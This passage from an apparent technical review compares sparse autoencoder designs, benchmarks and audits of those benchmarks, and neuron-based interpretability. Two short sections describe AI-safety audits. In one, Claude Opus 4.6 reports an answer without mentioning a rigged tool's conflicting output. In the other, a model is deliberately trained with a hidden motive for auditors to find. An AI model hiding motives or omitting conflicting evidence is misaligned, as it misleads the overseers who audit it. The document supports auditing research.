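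## The mechanisms compared on the same tests

Most comparisons so far come from papers that introduced one of the designs, and each paper used its own models, baselines and measures. Since 2025, researchers have also run many designs through the same tests. The table lists the mechanisms they chose from, along with SoftSAE.

| Mechanism | Fixed in advance | Learned, besides the encoder and dictionary | Does the count vary by input? | Does it shrink activations? | What needs tuning |
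|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 with ReLU | Penalty coefficient λ | Nothing more (one offset sets both the cutoff and the shrinkage) | Yes | Yes | λ |
| Gated | λ | A second offset and a scale for each latent | Yes | Hardly | λ |
| JumpReLU | λ and the window width | A threshold for each latent | Yes | No, or slightly with a tanh penalty | λ and the window width |
| TopK | k for every input | Nothing more | No | No | k |
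| BatchTopK | Average k | One threshold for all latents, estimated after training | Yes | No | Average k |
| SoftSAE | Target average k | A small network that predicts k for each input | Yes | Not after the switch to hard selection | Average k and the softness of the selection |
| Matryoshka | Sizes of the nested dictionaries | Depends on the selection rule | Depends on the selection rule | Depends on the selection rule | Dictionary sizes, plus whatever the selection rule needs |

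In the running example, the Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK rules can all select the same five latents at full strength. They can therefore behave identically with a fixed dictionary, and any difference between them has to come from what the autoencoders learn in training.

Matryoshka is a training structure that needs a separate selection rule, such as BatchTopK or JumpReLU, to determine which latents are active. In the tests below, "Matryoshka" means Matryoshka with BatchTopK, so comparing it with plain BatchTopK isolates the effect of nesting.

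None of these tests includes SoftSAE, so the only evidence on it is still from Stępień and colleagues. Other designs with variable budgets continue to appear. For example, *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces BatchTopK's selection with sparsemax, a function that sets low scores to exactly zero and keeps a number of latents that varies with the input.

### SAEBench

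Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* and scored them on eight tests. The SAEs covered every design in the table except SoftSAE, plus p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active latents. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. All were trained on activations from either Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

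| Test | What the researchers do | What a good SAE achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replace activation vectors with their reconstructions | The model predicts text almost as well as before |
| Automated interpretability | Have GPT-4o-mini describe a latent, then use the description to pick out the passages that activate it | The picks are right |
| Sparse probing | Predict a label, such as a text's language, from one latent | The prediction is accurate |
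| Absorption | Look for words on which a first-letter latent is silent or weak and other latents compensate | There are few such words |
| RAVEL | Copy latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Zero the latents for an irrelevant attribute that a classifier relies on | The classifier switches to the relevant attribute |
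| Targeted probe perturbation | Zero the latents for one class, such as accountants | Only that class's classifier gets worse |
| Unlearning | Push latents for hazardous biology to negative values | The model fails questions on that subject and no others |

The spurious correlation removal test starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. Suppose it identifies the profession correctly for 60% of a balanced set of biographies, while a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%. If zeroing the 20 SAE latents most associated with gender raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, the SAE scores 0.5, because the accuracy gap has halved.

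Targeted probe perturbation needs no biased data. If zeroing the "accountant" latents lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2 points, the score is 0.08.

With 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and an L0 of up to 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first published the project's web page with a trial version of the benchmark. The page gives the L0 range as 20 to 200 and lists Matryoshka as only "near best" at sparse probing. Above an L0 of 200, the lead often disappeared. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka had no advantage at removing spurious correlations. The researchers suspect that the model is too small to represent concepts like professions strongly enough for the test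 to work.

Matryoshka's reconstructions were slightly worse than those of several other designs. When L0 was below 100, BatchTopK scored highest on loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. When L0 was between 100 and 500, the first five scored about the same.

The reconstruction ranking predicted the other results poorly. Matryoshka came fifth of seven at reconstruction but first on most of the tests that look for separate concepts. P-annealing reconstructed worse than Gated but had less absorption. L1 SAEs came last at reconstruction and did worse than every other design on four more tests, yet the widest ones had the best one-latent probing scores when L0 was above 200. The papers that introduced TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU mostly reported gains in reconstruction, and these four designs were often hard to tell apart on the other tests.

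Flaws in training can also distort a score. In the trial version of the benchmark, L1 SAEs seemed to show less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training of the L1 SAEs, those SAEs showed the most absorption. The team thinks the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents.

JumpReLU may have been at a similar disadvantage. According to *SynthSAEBench*, SAEBench trained it with Google DeepMind's original procedure, but on only a quarter of the roughly 2 billion tokens the procedure seems to require. SAEBench's results are therefore weak evidence of how well JumpReLU SAEs perform when trained with Anthropic's later recipe.

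Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability in every design. They also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs became worse at removing spurious correlations as width increased, but Matryoshka generally improved. The best L0 also depended on the test. Latents were easiest to describe when L0 was low, while scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation were best when L0 was above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, as *Sparse but Wrong* also argues.

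### Recovering known features

SAEBench can test only labeled concepts, which are a small part of what a language model represents. With artificial data, researchers know every feature and can check whether the SAE has found it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mentioned earlier, ran such a test on data with 3,200 features and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three out of 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly as BatchTopK. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

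In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred on about three inputs in a million and the most common on about 6% of inputs. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variance. The SAEs found almost only the common features. The researchers attribute this to the reconstruction error, which rare features hardly affect. The distribution they used implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most features with little effect on its average error.

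BatchTopK recovered every feature in the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, but those models had at most 50 features, usually at right angles. Here the features point in random directions in 100 dimensions, where two directions typically overlap by about 0.1. With an average of 20 features present, the overlaps add random interference of about 0.5 to every other feature's score, while a feature that is present has a strength of about 1. Even if the encoder used exactly the right directions, dozens of absent features would score higher than a typical present one.

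Overlap makes the task harder for every design, so it does not explain why TopK succeeded where BatchTopK failed. The researchers suggest that a fixed count leaves training less room to find alternative ways of representing the data, but they did not test this. The result is surprising because the number of features present usually ranged from about 15 to 25, and BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adjust to that variation.

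*SynthSAEBench* uses data closer to what researchers expect in a language model. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and two-thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a child feature can occur only when its parent does. Some features are also correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The comparison covered L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, with five training runs at each L0. To give the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs the same L0 as the others, the researchers had to adjust λ automatically throughout training.

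The results resemble SAEBench's. Matryoshka latents matched the true features best, in direction and in when they fired, even though the Matryoshka SAE explained relatively little variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were almost equal. Matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but poor latents. This pattern persisted when the researchers changed how often features occurred, how strongly they were correlated and how deep the family trees were. But when the strength of each feature varied a great deal, the L1 SAE's latents were closest to the true features in direction, and the researchers could not explain why.

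Every version of the data contained feature hierarchies, which may favor nesting, a design meant to keep general and specific features apart. The 3,200-feature data had no such hierarchies, and nesting gave no clear benefit there.

The comparison also left out TopK, the design that had done best in the 3,200-feature test. When the researchers behind that test ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench's data, they got a different ranking. The table shows the average cosine between each true feature and the closest latent:

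| | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka ranks last here but first in the *SynthSAEBench* results. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery. For example, *SynthSAEBench* matches each latent with a different feature and uses a modified AuxK loss to reduce dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs. Neither paper shows which of these differences reversed the order. Until someone trains all the designs with both sets of settings, results on artificial data do not clearly favor TopK or Matryoshka.

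### Random baselines on real activations

For a real language model, nobody can count the features an SAE has recovered. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asks instead whether a trained SAE scores better than one that could not have learned the right directions. The researchers built three baselines of the latter kind:

- Frozen decoder: the dictionary consists of random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
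- Soft-frozen decoder: each dictionary direction starts at random and may move, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights are random and never change, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.

The main experiment used SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.87 for the best baseline. It scored 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, compared with 0.69 for the best baseline, and 0.72 on causal editing, measured with RAVEL, compared with 0.73.

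These figures take the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on all of them. For BatchTopK, the averages over three training runs were:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
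| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scores close to the fully trained SAE on probing but well below it on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores close to it on editing but well below it on probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, real differences could have gone undetected in the remaining comparisons.

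The baselines are also not fully random. The directions in the table's frozen decoder were sampled from a distribution with the same covariance as real activation vectors, so they already favored the directions along which activations vary most. The soft-frozen decoder keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still lets a direction that starts at right angles to a feature turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6. The researchers correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of lining up closely with a given feature, but a partial match may be enough to edit the model's answers.

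In two of the three baselines, moreover, the encoder learns freely. This matters because probing and interpretability tests depend only on when latents fire, so a random dictionary cannot lower their scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the dictionary of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. Probing accuracy with five latents was 0.857, against 0.858 for the intact SAE, and interpretability stayed at 0.790. The score for causal editing, which uses the dictionary, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

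Chanin also randomized the encoder and decoder together while keeping L0 about the same. Probing accuracy dropped to 0.744, interpretability to 0.694 and editing to 0.291. The tests can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one, although someone who did not know the baseline might think a probing accuracy of 0.744 was good.

The frozen baselines show that good scores on these tests do not establish that an SAE has learned the right directions. Trained SAEs may still have learned them, and the researchers describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

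One of their conclusions goes further than the evidence. They take the close results of the frozen and trained versions of TopK on real activations as a sign that TopK's success at recovering artificial features does not carry over to language models. But if these tests can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, they also can't show whether TopK recovered the real features.

### An audit of the tests

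Chanin, who had helped create both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, checked six of the measures in SAEBench's software in three ways. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked the scores of other SAEs during training, and compared the scores of 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench's data with how well they had recovered the true features.

Repeated scoring gives the standard deviation between seeds. If two SAEs are each scored once, their scores must differ by more than about 3.93 times this standard deviation for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The table gives this threshold for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The correlations compare the ranking of SAEs on each test with their ranking by how closely their directions match the true ones.

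| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not tested in this form |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 | Not testable |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Not testable |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
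| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | About 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

The probing test with 113 datasets, a later addition to SAEBench, separated different designs more clearly than any other test except the reconstruction measures. This is probably because it uses more datasets and a more careful method of fitting the classifiers. Chanin also recommends reporting reconstruction error, the original probing test, RAVEL's combined score and automated interpretability, but advises against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation.

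With 10 latents, targeted probe perturbation gives scores near zero, smaller than the smallest reliable difference. Zeroing 50 or more latents gives larger scores, but these fell during training in all four SAEs that Chanin followed, as if training made the SAEs worse. On artificial data, the 10-latent score tracked true quality better when the classes were features too rare for the SAE to have learned (0.42) than when they were features it should have learned (−0.03). Chanin suspects that the score partly depends on how features mix.

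Spurious correlation removal can give better SAEs lower scores. Chanin built a perfect SAE for the artificial data, with the true features as its dictionary and their exact strengths as its activations. When the test zeroed 10 latents, this SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When it zeroed 50 or more, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. One possible reason, which the audit does not test, is that a good SAE represents an attribute like gender with a few latents. The several hundred other latents that the test zeroes would then carry unrelated information that the classifier needs. The score's correlation with true quality also depends on incidental settings. In a sample that included deliberately damaged SAEs, training the classifier on batches of 64 examples instead of 16 lowered that correlation from 0.79 to 0.54.

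Small differences between similar SAEs were unreliable on most of the tests. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance would explain: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the 113-dataset probing test and RAVEL's combined score. On several others, including both of the tests he rejects, a different variant scored best with each seed.

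The audit weakens SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka, since two of Matryoshka's five wins were on the tests that failed. Its win on absorption is harder to dismiss. Chanin did not audit that test, but Bussmann and colleagues had measured a very large gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK on it. The results on RAVEL also still favor Matryoshka, as do those on SynthSAEBench, which the audit used as its standard of true quality.

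Noise weakens comparisons among TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU more, because their scores were already close. For instance, a gap of 0.02 on the original one-latent probing test is well within the noise. The same caution applies to small adjustments within a design, such as Bussmann and colleagues' choice between three, five and ten nested dictionaries, unless the results hold over several training runs. The probing evidence in *Sparse but Wrong* for an L0 of around 200 is less vulnerable to noise, since it came from more than 100 tasks.

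## Using the features to interpret a network, and the case for neurons instead

Benchmarks mostly score a whole dictionary, but a researcher trying to explain a network's behavior works with a few latents at a time, on particular texts. The sparsity mechanism affects what the researcher can learn from them.

### From an activation to an explanation

Explaining a network with an SAE usually takes four steps:

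1. Run the network on a text and list the latents that are active on the token of interest.
2. Label each latent. A person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.
3. Test the label on new text by checking whether it predicts where the latent fires.
4. Remove or amplify the latent and check whether the network's behavior changes as the label suggests.

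L0 determines how many active latents there are to read. With an L0 of 50, a passage of 100 tokens gives 5,000 activations at a single layer. With an L0 of 200, roughly the level that *Sparse but Wrong* favored for two small models, it gives 20,000. Researchers therefore tend to read only the most strongly active latents, or those with the largest estimated effect on the output.

Labels based on the strongest examples may not fit the weak ones. Anthropic's 2023 latent for Arabic script, for instance, was much less reliable when it fired weakly. A sparsity rule that removes weak activations makes labels more accurate. An early post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, tested whether this alone explains why latents are easier to label than neurons. It used ReLU SAEs, whose offsets cut off weak activations. Without the offsets, the latents still did significantly better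 than neurons or random directions, so the directions themselves must have helped.

A test on new text should include passages that fit the label but may not activate the latent. Absorption can stop a general latent from activating on particular words, and a paraphrase can lower a latent's activation below the cutoff. The concept may also lack its own latent at one SAE width but have one at narrower and wider widths, as Peng and colleagues found for words starting with "a".

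To remove a latent, the researcher subtracts its activation times its decoder direction from the activation vector. This removes the whole feature only if the SAE recorded its full strength. In the running example, the fourth direction has a strength of 1.5 on "Canada":

| Sparsity rule | Latents listed for "Canada" | Recorded strength of the fourth | Strength left after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
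| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, average k = 2 | 3 | Not listed | 1.5 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2 | Not listed | 1.5 |

Shrinkage leaves a third of the feature in place, so the experiment underestimates the feature's effect. With TopK or BatchTopK at this budget, the researcher would not know there was a fourth feature to remove.

Amplifying a latent can also fail because its label describes the text that activates it, while the effect of amplifying it depends on what later layers do with its direction. Anthropic reports in its May 2026 *Circuits Updates* that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behavior.

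### Probing with latents or with raw activations

If latents isolate concepts, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting a concept in a network's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The inputs were activation vectors from the last token of each text, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. Five standard methods, including logistic regression, learned to predict the answer directly from these vectors. The SAE probes instead applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers.

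Someone with several methods would choose the one that did best on validation data, so the researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve performance on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

They had expected SAEs to be more useful when training data was scarce or unreliable. They tried as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, and random errors in up to half the training labels. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

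One likely reason is that the activation vector still contains information that the sparsity rule discards. If the probe's target concept were the second direction on "the", a probe on the raw vector could use its strength of 0.4, but a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1.0 would set it to zero. Consistent with this, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made little difference.

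The latents' labels helped improve some probes. One probe, trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, did badly when the researchers changed the language. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank the probe's eight latents by how relevant their labels were. The model ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for objects related to scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, by 0.024. The same procedure raised AUC by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment, but a probe for politicians needed all eight latents.

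Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes generalized better than probes on SAE latents, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team did not abandon SAEs, and the company released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

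All these tests begin with a concept that someone has already labeled, which favors methods trained on the labels. An SAE needs no labels, so its main use may be to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. The probing results weaken some examples of this use but don't refute the idea. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to look for spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. The latents seemed promising at first, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results.

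### Steering with latents or with prompts

Amplifying a latent can also steer a model, as Anthropic showed with the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared this approach with simpler steering methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It sampled 500 concepts at each of two layers per model from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it.

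For the methods that need training, GPT-4o-mini helped create 144 examples per concept, half of which contain the concept. The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Adding the result to the model's activations should make the model express the concept.

A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent response about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignored the user's question would therefore score 0.

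Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues note, however, that users can get around prompting with jailbreaks, and that prompting gives no insight into the model's internals.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. When they used a supervised method to select and label latents, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights. This suggests that many useful latents had unsuitable labels. However, supervised selection loses the advantage of not needing labeled data, and prompting did better than LoRA in the original benchmark.

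Jørgensen and Hansen also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering. This makes sense because steering changes one latent at a time and doesn't require anyone to read the full list of active latents.

### Latents that respond to signs of reasoning

To find latents that represent reasoning, several research groups have compared activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. But worked solutions also contain telltale words such as "wait" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that sparsity makes an SAE more likely to represent these cues than the reasoning itself.

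In their model, the activation vector on a reasoning text has two parts. One is a stable cue that always lies along the same direction. The other varies with the wording and the steps of the argument, and spreads randomly over many directions. Suppose each part has a length of about 3 and the L1 penalty has λ = 1, which subtracts 0.5 from the strength along each direction and sets anything below 0.5 to zero. The cue falls from 3.0 to 2.5. If the other part spreads over 100 directions, its typical strength along each is 0.3, and on average about 3% of its squared length survives. If it spreads over four directions, its typical strength along each is 1.5, and about 57% survives.

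Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they prove a similar theorem for TopK. Their model assumes that the SAE has exactly the right directions, so the share shrinks even with an ideal dictionary. The result depends on reasoning being spread across many directions. If reasoning consisted of a few recurring operations, each strong when it occurred, a sparse code could represent them well. The theorem covers only how a finished dictionary encodes a vector, not which directions an SAE learns in training.

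The experiments used six models, including two from the Gemma 3 family with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from general web text. They inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each latent into the web text. In the main results, this increased activation at least slightly for 45% to 90% of the latents, and by a large amount for 23% to 66%.

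The researchers gave 248 of the remaining latents to Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to write two kinds of counterexamples. One kind was text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half its maximum activation on the original reasoning examples. The other was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept its meaning but reduced the activation to under 5% of that maximum. Gemini found counterexamples for every latent, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

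Searching for counterexamples is a strict test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find them. Even the Arabic latent missed some Arabic text. Running the same search on latents with an uncontroversial meaning would show how many ordinary latents also fail. The first experiment doesn't depend on this search, and it still shows that a difference between two collections of text is weak evidence for a reasoning feature.

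Amplifying three of the latents did not improve reasoning either. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Ma and colleagues treat this as supplementary evidence, because changing a model's style can affect its score without changing how it reasons. They also leave open the possibility that reasoning is distributed across many latents, in which case no single latent would pass their tests.

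### An audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Latents can also be used to check an explanation from another source. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

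A new method, described below, suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed latents for "ends in 91" firing on the original problem and a latent for "ends in 92" firing on the tool's output. The precomputed answer had the stronger influence. This supported the explanation, though it is a single case.

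A new method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the sparse code with ordinary text. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation vector, and the reconstructor produces a new vector from that description alone. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two vectors. An NLA can describe anything that fits in a few paragraphs, rather than only listing items from a fixed vocabulary as an SAE does.

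This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of the preceding text, which gave an explained variance of about 30% to 40%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 60% and 80%. To check whether the text had become a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. This reduced the explained variance only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

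However, the descriptions often contain false details. The verbalizer might name a particular Korean king when the text only concerns historical records from his dynasty. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens. An SAE can't introduce false details this way, since each activation comes from a fixed calculation. A latent's label may be wrong, but it stays the same on every input, and a researcher can test it before relying on it.

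Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares how often an automated auditor finds a model's hidden motive with and without a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd behaviors, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. With an NLA but no access to the training data that had caused the motive, the auditor found it 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This result is more worrying for SAEs than the probing tests because SAEs should do best at discovering things nobody has labeled, though it concerns only one artificial model.

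NLAs take much more compute to use than SAEs, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation vector. Anthropic considers them impractical for reading every token of a long transcript. SAEs are better suited to searching large amounts of text.

### The case for reading neurons directly

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was largely mistaken. He had coauthored *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that described a neuron responding to both cat faces and car fronts.

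The essay attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 to architectural problems and weak tools rather than superposition. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. A neuron for cars in general in a smaller version might split into neurons for different kinds of cars in a larger one. Under superposition, a network short of neurons should instead combine unrelated concepts.

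Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B. Its MLP neurons can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata considers each sign, or pole, separately and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron that seems to have several meanings may have started with one and extended it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

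These figures differ greatly from Anthropic's 2023 ratings, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The models, the tools and the treatment of weak activations have all changed since then. The 2023 rater looked at examples from each neuron's full range of activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what one considers a single job and on how many weak activations one counts, and ignoring weak activations has the same effect as a sparsity rule.

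*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, applies this rule explicitly to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers kept only the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, much as TopK does with latents. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

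They also had AI agents describe individual neurons. With these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, which is easier than distinguishing them from closely related text. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

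### Comparing neurons with latents

Goodfire's results show that neurons can be readable, but not that they are as useful as latents for explaining a network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same task, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the correct verb form after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked neurons or latents by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. If the model still favors the correct verb when only a small set is kept, and no longer does when that set is removed, the set contains most of the relevant mechanism.

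About 200 MLP neurons came close to passing both tests perfectly and did roughly as well as SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, for two reasons. They often used the MLP's output, where the contributions of many neurons have already been added together. This made the necessary sets about 100 times larger. They also used a less accurate method of estimating influence. But verb agreement is a simple, well-studied task, and other behaviors may involve many more neurons.

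In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of an Anthropic fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and on prompts about the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons can still be polysemantic in the older sense, because a neuron can have different meanings in different texts without combining them on any one token.

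Neurons also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. In probing experiments, SAEs also did worse than methods trained on labels, but using neurons doesn't require training a dictionary first.

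The main published challenge to Goodfire's sparsity result concerns how many neurons remain after the weak ones are gone. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
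| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. Google DeepMind recommends SAEs with an L0 of 30 to 60 for the same family, which is far fewer units but gives a larger error. In the Gated SAE study, replacing the activations at one layer of Gemma-7B raised the loss by 19%, with about 12 active latents. The neuron experiments changed every layer and raised the loss by only 2.9%. A fair comparison would match the loss as well as the number of layers.

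Goodfire's 92.2% figure also excludes an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share it needs to keep to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already grouped similar tokens.

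The choice of text may matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that safety researchers most need explanations of unfamiliar behavior. It suggests repeating the neuron tests on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. SAE labels have the same problem, since they usually come from ordinary text.

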